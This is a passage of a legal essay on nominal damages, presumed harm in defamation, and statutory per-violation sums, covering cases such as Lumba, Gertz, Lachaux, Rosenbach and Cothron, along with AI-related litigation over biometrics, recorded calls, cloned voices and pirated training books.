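Fell and Field add that ordinary damages don't fit strict compensation well either. They mention a seller of shares who received damages when his buyer backed out, although he had resold the shares for more than the original price. Their examples show that courts often depart from actual loss, but not that someone entirely unharmed by a wrong deserves money.

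Another way to decide which wrongs should be actionable per se is to rank the interests that tort law protects. Tony Weir, who wrote a well-known casebook, said that the rights whose mere invasion is actionable are the most important ones. Murphy (2022), in *Tort's Hierarchy of Protected Interests*, accepts that one ranking is intuitively appealing but doubts that it explains which torts need no proof of damage.

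The details of the law support Murphy, and it seems safer to ask what a particular right is for than how high it ranks. Libel and slander both protect reputation, but only slander generally requires proof of special damage. Some textbooks explain the rule on trespass by the fear that intruders would provoke fights, which has little to do with the value of land. Murphy also searched a legal database for later tort cases that repeated Lord Camden's remark about the sacredness of property, and found none. Courts sometimes protect money better than health. A client can sue over a lost chance of financial gain, but a patient in England cannot sue over a reduced chance of recovering from cancer.

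### What courts award

Courts often find for a claimant who has shown no loss but award almost nothing. In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the Home Secretary had applied an unlawful, unpublished policy to keep foreign citizens in detention after their prison sentences, pending deportation. The claimants won but received only nominal damages, because she would certainly have detained them under a lawful policy too.

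Six of the nine UK Supreme Court judges who heard the case held that the detention was unlawful even though a lawful decision would have had the same result. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011), a different group of six held that this did affect the amount of damages, and that the claimants should receive £1.

Lord Dyson, who gave the leading judgment, disapproved of an earlier case in which a man had won £500 because the police held him from 5.25 to 7.45 one morning without a compulsory review. Dyson said the man had lost two hours and twenty minutes of freedom if a review would have led to his release, and nothing otherwise. He also refused to introduce separate vindicatory damages into English law, calling them an "unruly horse". He thought compensation, nominal damages, declarations and, in bad cases, punitive damages were enough.

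The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries, had approved extra awards for violations of the constitution of Trinidad and Tobago in the case of a man whom a policeman had repeatedly beaten. The court said the extra sum could reflect public outrage and deter further breaches. Dyson thought those reasons were very close to punishment.

Steven Lewis, the claimant in the Australian case, was sentenced to 12 months, to be served in separate short periods, for smashing a glass into someone's face. After he failed to report several times, a board cancelled the arrangement without giving him a fair hearing, and he spent 82 days in full-time custody. The trial judge valued such an imprisonment at $100,000, according to the University of Melbourne's *Lewis v Australian Capital Territory*, but awarded only nominal damages because Lewis would have been imprisoned even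 after a fair hearing. Lewis appealed, and the High Court of Australia left the award at $1.

The five judges agreed on the result but not on all the reasons. Two thought that Lewis had suffered no real loss, because a man under sentence had only a weak right to be free. Justice Gageler compared what happened with what would have happened if every official had obeyed the law. He added that a government could not reduce an award by proving that it would have locked the person up unlawfully in some other way. Justice Gordon separated liability from compensation. She wrote that Lewis could sue without proving harm and that the one-dollar award marked the violation of his right, but that anything more had to reflect what he had lost.

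Steel's coma example doesn't show the tension he sees between these rulings and the awards for invaded privacy. The law required officials to imprison Lewis, whereas nobody could lawfully have posted the pictures. The rulings and the awards do conflict if the subject would have published the pictures herself.

The High Court of Australia was far more generous in *Plenty v Dillon* (1991), which Edelman describes. Two policemen entered a farm to deliver a court summons, although the owner, Mr Plenty, had insisted that they send it by post. They left it on the car seat beside him, and a struggle and an arrest followed. The trial judge called any trespass trifling, but the High Court disagreed and held that Plenty should receive a substantial sum. He eventually got $167,000, including interest, compared with Lewis's dollar, though the amount may partly reflect the struggle and arrest. The policemen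 also had no lawful power to enter and knew that Plenty objected.

The violation and the punishment are easier to tell apart in *Jacque v Steenberg Homes* (1997), a Wisconsin case. Steenberg had to deliver a mobile home to a neighbour of Harvey and Lois Jacque, an elderly couple. Snow blocked the private road, so the company asked to cross the Jacques' field, and they repeatedly refused. Its workers cleared a path through the snow and hauled the home across anyway, without damaging the land.

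The jury awarded $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge struck out the punitive damages because Wisconsin courts had allowed them only on top of compensation for actual harm. The state's supreme court restored them. The judges reasoned that the harm was the loss of the right to keep others out. They added that a $30 fine, like the one the company had received, would not discourage anyone, and that landowners who could not rely on the courts might defend their land themselves.

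Edelman retells a Roman story that illustrates the same point about token sums. The law set the penalty for a minor assault at 25 small coins, which inflation had made almost worthless. A man named Lucius Veratius went around slapping people he disliked while a slave followed and paid each victim 25 coins.

### When each argument holds

Courts and legislatures have good reason to presume harm when:

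- most victims of that kind of wrong suffer harm, and by a wide margin if many of them could prove it;
- the evidence that would connect the harm to the wrong is usually out of the claimant's reach, for example because it lies in strangers' unspoken decisions or the defendant's records;
- the defendant may try to disprove the harm, and pays at most a token sum if it succeeds.

They have good reason to give a remedy for the violation itself when:

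- the right protects a person's control over something, such as her body, her home or intimate pictures of her, and not only her wealth;
- people can tell where the right begins and ends without asking what harm followed, as they can with a garden fence but could not with the shared stream in *Embrey v Owen*;
- the violation is more than trivial;
- the remedy fits the defendant's conduct. An injunction, a declaration or a token sum can be appropriate even without fault. A large sum needs more, such as a deliberate violation or a refusal to put things right after learning of it, and it is hard to defend if the same thing would lawfully have happened anyway.

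## Why did defamation law turn back towards proof of harm?

The old law of libel favoured claimants more than the arguments for presuming harm justify. In England the presumption could not be rebutted, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Lachaux*, so a defendant was liable even if he could prove that his words had done no damage. American courts generally let him offer that proof, but he still had to pay at least nominal damages.

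Critics of the rule worried most about juries, which set damages with little guidance. In 1973 Anita Brewer and her husband John, a former football star, sued the publisher of a Memphis newspaper over an item that wrongly placed her in Las Vegas and called the couple divorced. According to *Brewer v. Memphis Publishing Company Inc* (1980), the first jury awarded them $400,000 each. The judge thought this unconscionable and ordered a new trial on the amount. A second jury awarded her $250,000 and him $150,000 for the same item. They accepted a reduction to $100,000 and $50,000, but the newspaper still appealed.

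The prospect of such a trial affects what editors print. Suppose an editor believes a story about a corrupt builder, but her source will not testify. If she prints it and is sued, she has to prove that it is true, and if she fails, a jury can award damages without any evidence of loss. She loses almost nothing by dropping the story, but her readers never learn about it.

### Gertz and the end of strict liability

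The US Supreme Court first acted on this worry in *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964). A police commissioner in Alabama had sued over an advertisement supporting civil rights demonstrators, which contained some errors about the police. A jury awarded him $500,000. The newspaper's only defence under Alabama law was truth, so neither good faith nor care could help it. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents public officials from recovering damages for false statements about their official conduct unless they prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court soon applied the same rule to public figures, such as a famous football coach.

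The US Supreme Court considered defamation of private individuals in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. *American Opinion*, the magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society, accused him of arranging a "frame-up" of the policeman and linked him to Communism. The jury did not have to find fault, and the judge allowed it to presume damages.

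The justices ordered a new trial by five votes to four. They held that states could choose their own standard of fault for private claimants, as long as they required some fault. The justices reasoned that private people deserved more protection than politicians because they had not sought attention and could not easily answer a lie in the press. But a private claimant who proved only carelessness could recover only for "actual injury". Presumed and punitive damages required actual malice.

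The majority called the old rule "an oddity of tort law" because it allowed compensation without evidence of loss. They feared that juries would use the rule to punish unpopular opinions, and they saw no substantial public interest in paying a claimant far more than she had lost.

Their idea of actual injury was broad, however, and included damage to a person's standing in the community, humiliation and mental suffering. The claimant needed evidence of these harms but did not have to put a dollar value on them. This is much easier than proving special damage, as most slander claimants must.

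Justice Byron White dissented. He knew of no hard facts showing that libel suits by private citizens stopped newspapers from printing the truth, and the majority had cited none. He also asked why a jury could presume harm from a deliberate falsehood but not from a careless one, when both hurt the victim equally. His objection is good if presumed damages are only an estimate of harm, but weaker if they are also a response to the publisher's conduct, as the award to Artemus Jones seems to have been.

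### A credit report with five readers

On 26 July 1976 Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reporting agency, told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. The person who had filed was a former Greenmoss employee. The agency paid a 17-year-old high school student to read bankruptcy papers, and he had confused the employee with the company. The agency usually checked such reports with the company involved, but it didn't check this one.

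The president of Greenmoss heard about the report from his bank the same day. The agency sent a correction about a week later but twice refused to tell him who had received the original. A jury awarded $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages.

In *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc.* (1985), five of the nine US Supreme Court justices upheld the award, though no opinion had a majority. Justice Powell, writing for three of them, reasoned that the First Amendment gives less protection to speech on matters of private concern. He thought a confidential report to five businesses added nothing to public debate, and that the profit motive would keep agencies reporting. Given that weaker First Amendment interest, he accepted the traditional reason for presuming harm, which is that harm is often impossible to prove even when it is serious and almost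 certain. Justice Brennan, writing for the four dissenters, considered presumed and punitive damages too blunt an instrument even for private speech.

The agency's silence about who received the report supports Powell's point about proof. Greenmoss could hardly ask lenders whether the report had influenced them when only the agency knew who they were. But the difficulty of proof cannot explain the $300,000 award, which was never meant to estimate Greenmoss's loss.

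Powell also mentioned one of the few attempts to measure whether libel law silences anyone, a study of commercial credit that a federal appeals court had cited. Reporting agencies in Spokane, Washington, had special protection from libel suits, while those in Boise, Idaho, did not. The court concluded that the lack of protection did not inhibit business. Two cities are a small sample, and the finding may not apply to newspapers, because a newspaper can drop one risky story and still sell the paper, while credit agencies sell information that their customers need.

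After these decisions, the constitutional limits look like this:

| Claimant and subject | Fault the claimant must prove | When a jury may presume damages |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure, on a matter connected with the public role | Actual malice | Once the claimant has proved actual malice |
| Private individual, on a matter of public concern | At least carelessness | Only if the claimant proves actual malice |
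| Private individual, on a matter of private concern | Usually carelessness under state law; the Supreme Court has not settled whether the Constitution requires any fault | Without actual malice, if state law allows it |

States can protect speakers further. In *Old Stinking, Old Nasty, Old Itchy Old Toad*, Sipe (2008) reports that Indiana courts have required even private claimants to prove actual malice when the subject is of public concern. She also wants the state to abolish presumed damages.

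### Tennessee and New Jersey

In June 1971 the *Memphis Press-Scimitar* reported that a woman had gone to the home of Ruth Nichols, found her own husband there with Mrs Nichols, and shot at them both, hitting Mrs Nichols in the arm. The newspaper left out that Mr Nichols and two neighbours had been sitting in the living room with them, so readers could easily conclude that the woman had caught two lovers.

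In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), the newspaper argued that every important fact in its article was true. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that true facts were no defence if together they conveyed a false meaning. It adopted negligence as the standard of fault and sent the case back for a new trial.

The Tennessee judges also changed the rule on harm. Until then the state had presumed harm only if the insult was plain from the words themselves. If the words were damaging only to readers who knew some further fact, the claimant had to prove financial loss. The judges' example was a newspaper that falsely reported that a woman married for a month had given birth to twins. They abolished this distinction and required every claimant to prove injury. They took *Gertz* to have ended presumed damages, although the US Supreme Court had still allowed them where a claimant proves actual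 malice.

Mrs Nichols had the kind of evidence the new rule required. She testified that friends had turned against her and that she had changed her telephone number four times because of abusive calls. One of her husband's coworkers told the court what people were calling her.

In *Emerson v. Garner*, a 1987 Tennessee case, a claimant lost his punitive damages because he had suffered no actual damage. In *Austin v. Plese*, the Tennessee Court of Appeals found no evidence that the claimant's reputation had suffered and cut her judgment from $95,100 to $75,100. She still received money for emotional distress, so the proof rule reduced her award without defeating her claim.

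New Jersey kept a presumption of harm but reduced what it was worth. In *W.J.A. v. D.A.* (2012), which uses false names, Dave Adams had accused his uncle, Wayne Anderson, of sexually abusing him as a child. In 2002 a jury found the accusation false and awarded Anderson $50,000. Five years later Adams repeated it on a website that gave Anderson's name and address and stated the aim of telling every US citizen. He took the site down within the month after Anderson's lawyer threatened to sue.

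Anderson sued anyway, and his lawyer conceded that he had no evidence of actual damage. The trial judge asked whether anyone had mentioned the website to Anderson by any means, and dismissed the case. The state's supreme court revived it, reasoning that the internet made the presumption of damage more useful because a private person could hardly search the whole world for readers who now thought less of him.

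But they accepted that juries had no sound way to value unproved harm. A claimant without evidence of harm could therefore go to trial and win nominal damages, but needed proof to win any further compensation. Nominal damages could also support a punitive award in a suitable case. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help, reported that lawyers had asked the court to abolish presumed damages entirely.

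The argument about the internet is only partly convincing, because a website's operator may have records of visits, which a court could order them to produce.

The New Jersey judges placed their state in the majority. They listed twelve other states that had kept presumed damages and five where courts had abolished them. They counted New York among the five based on an intermediate court's ruling. The list omits Tennessee.

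### Serious harm in England and Australia

English judges first moved back towards proof of harm in suits over statements that very few people had read. In *Jameel v Dow Jones* (2005), a Saudi businessman sued the publishers of the *Wall Street Journal* over an online article that he said accused him of funding terrorism. Only five people in England and Wales had read it. The Court of Appeal kept the presumption of harm but struck out the claim as an abuse of process, because so little was at stake.

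The report about Greenmoss also had five readers, and the company kept its $350,000 in damages. A court can learn little from the number of readers alone, because a false report may do no harm if it goes to five strangers but can ruin a company if it goes to its five lenders.

In *Thornton v Telegraph Media Group* (2011), another English judge held that words were defamatory only if they substantially affected other people's attitude to the claimant, or tended to do so. The test still depended mainly on the words themselves.

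Parliament went further in the Defamation Act 2013, partly in response to complaints about foreigners who were barely known in Britain but sued there for substantial damages. Under section 1, a claimant must show that publication has seriously harmed his reputation or probably will. For a business, the harm must be serious financial loss. The Act also removed two of the four categories of slander that needed no proof of special damage, accusations of having a contagious disease and accusations of a woman's unchastity.

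The courts took six years to settle what section 1 meant. Bruno Lachaux, a French aerospace engineer, was living in the United Arab Emirates when his marriage to a British woman ended. In 2014 several British newspapers published articles that accused him of violence towards her and of falsely accusing her of abducting their son. The publishers argued that he had not shown serious harm. His lawyers replied that the words only had to be of a kind that tends to cause such harm.

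In 2019 the UK Supreme Court agreed with the publishers about the law. Lord Sumption reasoned that "has caused" refers to something that has happened, which nobody can establish just by reading the published words, and that "likely to cause" must refer to actual consequences in the future. The rule for businesses supported this reading, since nobody can tell from an article how much money a company lost. If the tendency of the words were still decisive, Parliament would have changed very little, because a grave accusation would still have been defamatory even if it reached hardly anyone or no reader believed it.

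Lachaux still won, and he did not have to call readers to say that they now thought less of him. The trial judge inferred serious harm from the gravity of the accusations, the size of the readership, and evidence that at least one person who knew him had seen them. Other readers probably knew him too, or would meet him later. The newspapers also could not rely on similar stories in other papers. Otherwise, each publisher could have blamed the others, and he might have recovered from none of them.

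English libel claimants still do not have to prove special damage, so Lord Sumption denied that the Act had abolished the category of defamation actionable per se. But a claimant now has to prove damage in the ordinary sense of the word, because she must show serious harm to her reputation, even if she has lost no money.

Most Australian states and territories have adopted a similar test since July 2021. The claimant must prove serious harm, and a judge can decide that question before the trial. Before suing, the claimant must also send the publisher a "concerns notice" that identifies the words and the harm, which gives the publisher a chance to correct the words. *Media and Defamation*, a review of 2025 by the Australian law firm Wotton Kearney, reports that these requirements are filtering out weaker claims, though this is the impression of practitioners rather than a count.

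### Fewer claims, for uncertain reasons

The number of defamation claims issued in London's specialist list fell from 323 in 2019 to 147 in 2020, according to Inforrm's *Media and Communications List analysis of claims issued in 2024* (2024), a review by a media law blog. It rose to 168 in 2021, then fell each year to 101 in 2024. Six of the 2024 claims were against national newspapers, compared with 21 in 2020.

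The fall in claims after 2019 fits the timing of the *Lachaux* decision that June, but there are other possible explanations. The pandemic began in 2020. Inforrm mentions the huge cost of a trial as well as the serious harm test, and warns that court staff do not always classify claims accurately. The 2019 peak also came five years after the Act took effect, although the Court of Appeal's reading of section 1, which was easier for claimants to satisfy, still applied for the first half of that year. In 2013, before the Act was in force, The Independent reported that claims against media companies were falling, while a lawyer it quoted was seeing more individuals in court over emails about colleagues and rivals.

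Ireland had no general serious harm test in these years, but defamation claims in its High Court fell by 71 per cent between 2015 and 2024, from 212 to 61, according to figures from the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The English fall from 2019 to 2024 was 69 per cent. A fall of that size can evidently happen in one court without any change in what claimants must prove. Claims in Ireland's lower Circuit Court rose from 25 in 2014 to 228 in 2024, so the total across the two Irish courts went up.

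These figures are all counts of claims issued, so a fall could mean that weak claims have disappeared or that people with good ones no longer dare to sue. Individual outcomes are hard to interpret too. In August 2025 a judge dismissed the YouTuber Mohammed Hijab's claim over an article in *The Spectator*. According to *Take 10* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm RPC, he lost both on serious harm and because the article was true, so he would have lost under the old rule as well.

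### Harm that the claimant cannot trace

White objected mainly that the proof rule shuts out people with real injuries. The only witnesses to the damage are those who read the lie, and they may not want to admit that it influenced them.

Courts have since softened the rule enough to help many of these people. If a local newspaper falsely accused a dentist of drinking before work, an English judge could infer serious harm from the accusation and the newspaper's circulation, even if the dentist could not name one patient who had left. In Tennessee, the dentist could testify about her distress, though she might get nothing for the lost patients. The English approach seems better because it in effect presumes harm where harm is most probable and lets the publisher rebut that presumption.

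That still leaves some people without a remedy. Suppose someone posts on a forum that a tenant wrecked her last flat, and the forum keeps no record of its readers. Three landlords then turn her down without giving a reason. She has little evidence of who read the post, and the accusation may not be grave enough for a court to infer harm from it alone. The old presumption of harm would have helped her, but it would have helped her equally if no landlord had seen the post. Nobody knows which situation is more common, because court records don't include people who never sue.

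The strongest argument for letting her sue may be that it would help her clear her name, rather than compensate her. Lord Hailsham, an English judge, said in 1972 that a libel can resurface years later, so the victim needs an award large enough to convince a bystander that the charge was baseless. A public judgment that the statement was false would do this more directly than a sum of money. White similarly proposed in 1985 to limit damages and let claimants obtain a judgment of falsity without proving actual malice, since he thought most of them cared more about clearing their names than about money.

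Research from the same period supports him. When a University of Iowa team interviewed people who had sued the American media for libel, most said they had mainly wanted to correct the record or punish the publisher, and only a minority named money. People may prefer to give a respectable motive once a case is over, but many also said that a prompt correction would have kept them from suing.

New Jersey's nominal damages come close to what White wanted. In England a court can order a losing defendant to publish a summary of the judgment, but only if the claimant has first proved serious harm. Such remedies are hard to extend because a trial can be very expensive even if the verdict is one dollar. In 1623 Parliament dealt with small slander claims by limiting the legal costs a winner could recover. Suits to establish falsity would need a similar limit, or publishers would keep dropping risky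 stories for fear of legal costs.

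## What happened when statutes set a fixed sum for each violation?

New Jersey's judges accepted in 2012 that juries had no sound way to value harm that nobody had proved. A legislature can avoid this problem by fixing the sum itself. The Statute of Anne, the English copyright act of 1710, set a penalty of a penny for every sheet of an unlawfully printed book and gave half to the person who sued. Many modern American statutes also make the loser pay the winner's legal fees, so lawyers can afford to take small claims.

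American courts also allow class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The most a defendant can owe is then the number of people, times the violations per person, times the fixed sum. Suppose a company's AI system answers the phone for shops and unlawfully records 100,000 callers, and the statute sets $1,000 per violation. The company owes up to $100 million if each caller counts once, but up to $1.2 billion if each person called twelve times and every call counts.

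### A thumbprint at an amusement park

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the best-known test of such a statute. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of a person's eyes, hands or face. Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. A person "aggrieved" by a violation can claim $1,000 if the company was careless and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or the actual loss if that is greater.

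In 2014 Stacy Rosenbach bought her 14-year-old son Alexander a season pass to a Six Flags park in Illinois, and staff scanned his thumb when he arrived on a school trip. She learned of the scan when he came home without any paperwork. She sued on his behalf but did not allege that anyone had misused his thumbprint. Six Flags argued that Alexander was not "aggrieved" because he had suffered no harm.

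In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019), Chief Justice Karmeier wrote for a unanimous Illinois Supreme Court that a violation of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act was enough to sue and that "no additional consequences need be pleaded or proved". He reasoned that the Act gives people the power to refuse collection of their biometric data, and that a company that never asks takes that power away. He also argued that making people wait for a loss would defeat the Act's deterrent purpose, because nobody can replace a fingerprint as they would a stolen account number and private lawsuits were the only means of enforcement.

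Neither argument depends on Alexander having been harmed. The Act sets a sum only for careless, reckless and intentional violations, so a company that was not at fault does not owe one.

Karmeier thought compliance would be easy. In *Illinois Supreme Court Authorizes Biometric Lawsuits Without Any Allegation of Harm* (2019), a post on his blog, the American law professor Eric Goldman called this an unsupported factual claim. His objection is weak in the case of Six Flags, which already had the mother's details from her online purchase. It is much stronger for software that sorts photographs by face, because the people in the pictures may have no dealings with the company.

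### Seventeen billion dollars for fingerprint scans

White Castle, a hamburger chain, had its workers scan a fingerprint to open their pay records and computers. Latrina Cothron, a manager, sued in 2018. The company argued that she had sued years too late, because any violation had happened at her first scan after the Act took effect in 2008.

In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held 4–3 that an employee had a new claim each time the company scanned her fingerprint. The majority reasoned that otherwise a company that had already broken the law would have little reason to start obeying it. The dissenters would have counted only the first scan.

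White Castle warned that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former workers, or about $1.8 million each. At $5,000 a scan, a worker who scanned once a shift would reach that amount in less than a year and a half. A single $5,000 payment to each worker would total $47.5 million.

The majority thought the Act's wording required this result, even if it was harsh. But they pointed out that the Act says a claimant "may" recover these sums, so a trial judge could award less, and they found no sign that the legislature wanted to destroy businesses. They also asked the legislature to reconsider the question.

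The case of the railway company BNSF shows how much this discretion matters. In 2022 a jury found that BNSF had broken the Act 45,600 times, once for each driver whose fingerprints it had taken at its gates. The judge ordered the company to pay $5,000 per violation, or $228 million. After the White Castle ruling he withdrew the award and ordered a new trial on the amount, and BNSF settled for $75 million. White Castle itself settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, less than a thousandth of its own estimate.

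### One payment per person

Illinois amended the Act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same kind of data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". Another clause does the same for repeated disclosure to others, so a person might still claim once for collection and once for disclosure.

The legislature did not say whether the change applied to lawsuits already under way. Several trial judges held that it did not, as Canter notes in *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, but the federal appeals court for the region held in April 2026 that it did. One claimant, a truck driver named Reginald Clay, said that Union Pacific, another railway, had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million.

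In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), Chief Judge Brennan reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, and that Illinois courts apply such changes to pending cases. The legislature did not change companies' duties under the Act, so a new scan can still give a worker a new claim, and more time to sue, without increasing what the worker can collect. That seems a better answer to the White Castle majority's worry than multiplying the sum by the number of scans.

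The ruling is a prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and that court could still disagree. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect the ruling to reduce settlements anyway. It may also push some cases out of federal court, according to *BIPA Cases*, a note by the law firm Jackson Lewis, because federal judges can hear many state-law disputes only when enough money is at stake.

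The lawsuits have continued. In one of the other cases that Brennan decided, a trial judge has since allowed a trucking company's former employee to sue on behalf of a class (Law360, *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*). A suit against Union Pacific that could cover thousands of drivers can also proceed (Bilyk, 2026, *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit*).

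Counting violations per person instead of per scan does little to limit liability for a company with millions of users. Apple faces an Illinois class action over face scans by its Photos app. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reports that the case can go ahead after an appeals court refused to hear Apple's challenge to the class. The $32.5bn equals one payment of $5,000 to each of 6.5 million people.

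### Pirated books

US copyright law produced the largest payment so far by an AI developer. A copyright owner who registered in time can choose a fixed sum instead of proving a loss, usually between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A company that copies one book a thousand times therefore owes only one sum.

Authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled that training the model on their books was fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent. But he found that Anthropic had violated their rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library". The remaining claim was therefore about how the company got its books, and no author had to show that Claude had reproduced a sentence.

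Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. The payment per book is four times the usual statutory minimum and probably more than a hundred times the price of a copy.

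At the statutory minimum, 482,000 books would have cost Anthropic about $360 million, and at $150,000 each, about $72 billion. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters story, put the possible damages at trial in the hundreds of billions, which assumes many more books than the settlement covers. Some authors objected that the settlement was too small. The judge replied that they had not weighed the risks of a trial realistically.

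The administrators planned to send the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. They will send the rest after Anthropic pays its last instalment. Some authors and publishers left the class and are suing separately.

### Recorded calls and cloned voices

California's wiretap law, the Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, lets a person sue for $5,000 per violation if someone records or listens in on her confidential call without everyone's consent. The statute expressly allows the suit even if she suffered no actual damages. Lawyers now use it against companies whose AI systems handle customer calls.

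In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google, whose software transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the human agents. Google argued that it was only a tool of the company on the other end of the line, like a tape recorder. Federal judges in California disagree about how to decide this. Some ask whether the software supplier actually used the calls for its own purposes, while others ask only whether it could have. In February 2025 the judge in Google's case chose the second test and let the claim proceed.

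That August, another judge let a woman pursue a similar suit against ConverseNow, whose AI system had taken her pizza order by phone. Neither ruling awarded anything or found that a company had broken the law. But the second test matters greatly for AI developers, since almost any company that receives a recording could use it to improve a model.

The wording of the 1967 statute adds to the uncertainty. In October 2025, in a case about an eating-disorder clinic's website, Judge Vince Chhabria called the statute's language "a total mess" and urged the legislature to rewrite it. Companies can find it hard to avoid a $5,000 violation when judges disagree about what counts as one. California's Senate had voted that June to exempt recording for ordinary commercial purposes, but the bill did not pass the Assembly that year.

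A third statute covers an AI system's output directly. The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. The recipient can claim $500 per call, and a court can triple that if the caller acted knowingly. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission, which administers the statute, declared that AI-generated voices count as artificial.

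State investigators estimated the number of calls at 5,000 to 25,000. If the Act covered all of them, recipients could have claimed between $2.5 million and $12.5 million in total before any tripling. Several voters and the League of Women Voters sued the organiser and the phone companies. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that trial judges need not follow the agency's reading of the Act, though a synthetic voice seems clearly artificial.

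Under this Act, the person who answers the phone can sue, even if the call was truthful. A singer or politician whose voice was cloned has no claim under it. Several newer statutes set fixed sums for sexual images and let the person depicted sue.

### Chatbot laws that still ask for an injury

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

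Anyone who "suffers an injury in fact" because of a violation can claim legal fees plus the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A 15-year-old who never gets the reminders but comes to no harm has no claim, but if he loses sleep and becomes ill because of the missing reminders, he can collect $1,000 per violation without proving what the illness cost. Claimants therefore don't have to prove the amount of damage, but they must still prove that the violation caused some.

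The phrase "injury in fact" comes from federal standing law, where it can include some harms that involve no financial loss. California's judges will have to decide whether distress or a broken promise of safety qualifies, and how to count violations. If each missed reminder is a separate violation, a nine-hour session could produce three.

Other states have been no more generous to plaintiffs. Washington's 2026 chatbot law is enforced through the state's consumer protection act, which lets people sue only for injury to their "business or property". That excludes most of the harm a distressed teenager would complain of. Oregon's 2026 law offers $1,000 per violation to people harmed by one. New York's law, in force since November 2025, leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek penalties that go to the state.

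| US statute | Fixed sum | What counts as one violation | Must the claimant show harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric privacy act | $1,000, or $5,000 if intentional or reckless | Since 2024, each person, for repeated collection by the same method | No |
| Copyright Act | Usually $750 to $30,000, up to $150,000 if wilful | Each work | No |
| California wiretap law | $5,000 | Each violation | No |
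| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | $500, up to $1,500 if knowing | Each call | No |
| California SB 243 | $1,000 | Each violation, which the law does not define | Yes |

### The federal courts' own requirement

A claimant may have to show harm to sue in federal court even if the statute does not require it. The US Constitution limits federal judges to real disputes, and the Supreme Court interprets this to require standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can redress.

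In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued a people-search website that had described him as wealthy, married and a parent, all of which he said was untrue. A credit reporting statute allowed damages of $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation. The Supreme Court held that Congress can create new rights, but that breaking a statutory procedure does not automatically injure anyone. A wrong postcode, for example, would rarely hurt anyone. The Court sent the case back, and the lower court found the errors about Robins serious enough for him to sue.

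The rule had much larger effects in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, without checking birth dates. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report said he might be on the list. He brought a class action for 8,185 people with the same false warning in their files. A jury awarded each of them about $984 in statutory damages and $6,353 in punitive damages, a total of more than $60 million.

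The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that 6,332 of the class members had no standing to claim damages. TransUnion had sent the reports of the other 1,853 to businesses, which the majority compared to defamation. The 6,332 also had false warnings in their files, but no business had seen those warnings during the period in question. Justice Kavanaugh compared this to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. He said a risk of future harm might support an injunction, but not damages.

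Under Kavanaugh's approach, a court asks whether the harm closely resembles one for which courts have traditionally allowed claims. A statute is therefore more likely to survive if it copies an old tort that needed no proof of loss. A chatbot's accusation would probably pass this test if a stranger has read it, but an accusation that a model could produce and never has probably would not.

Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that the violation of a private right had historically been enough to let a person sue. Earlier that year he had written for eight justices in *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski*. Chike Uzuegbunam, a student in Georgia, sued after campus officials stopped him from speaking about his faith. The college then dropped its policy, but Thomas held that the case could continue on a claim for nominal damages. His opinion cited Chief Justice Holt's dissent in *Ashby v White*.

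The two decisions are compatible because they concern different parts of standing. Nominal damages can redress a completed violation, but the claimant must first have suffered a concrete injury, as Uzuegbunam did when he was silenced. Nominal damages would not have given the 6,332 class members in TransUnion standing, because they had no such injury.

State courts do not have to follow the federal rule that a plaintiff must have a concrete injury, so many claims have moved there. Christine Bryant sued a vending-machine operator in an Illinois court because its machines took her fingerprint. The company moved the case to federal court, and Bryant tried to get it sent back by arguing that she had suffered no concrete injury. In 2020 the federal appeals court held that she had suffered one, because the company took her fingerprint without giving her the information she needed to decide whether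 to consent.

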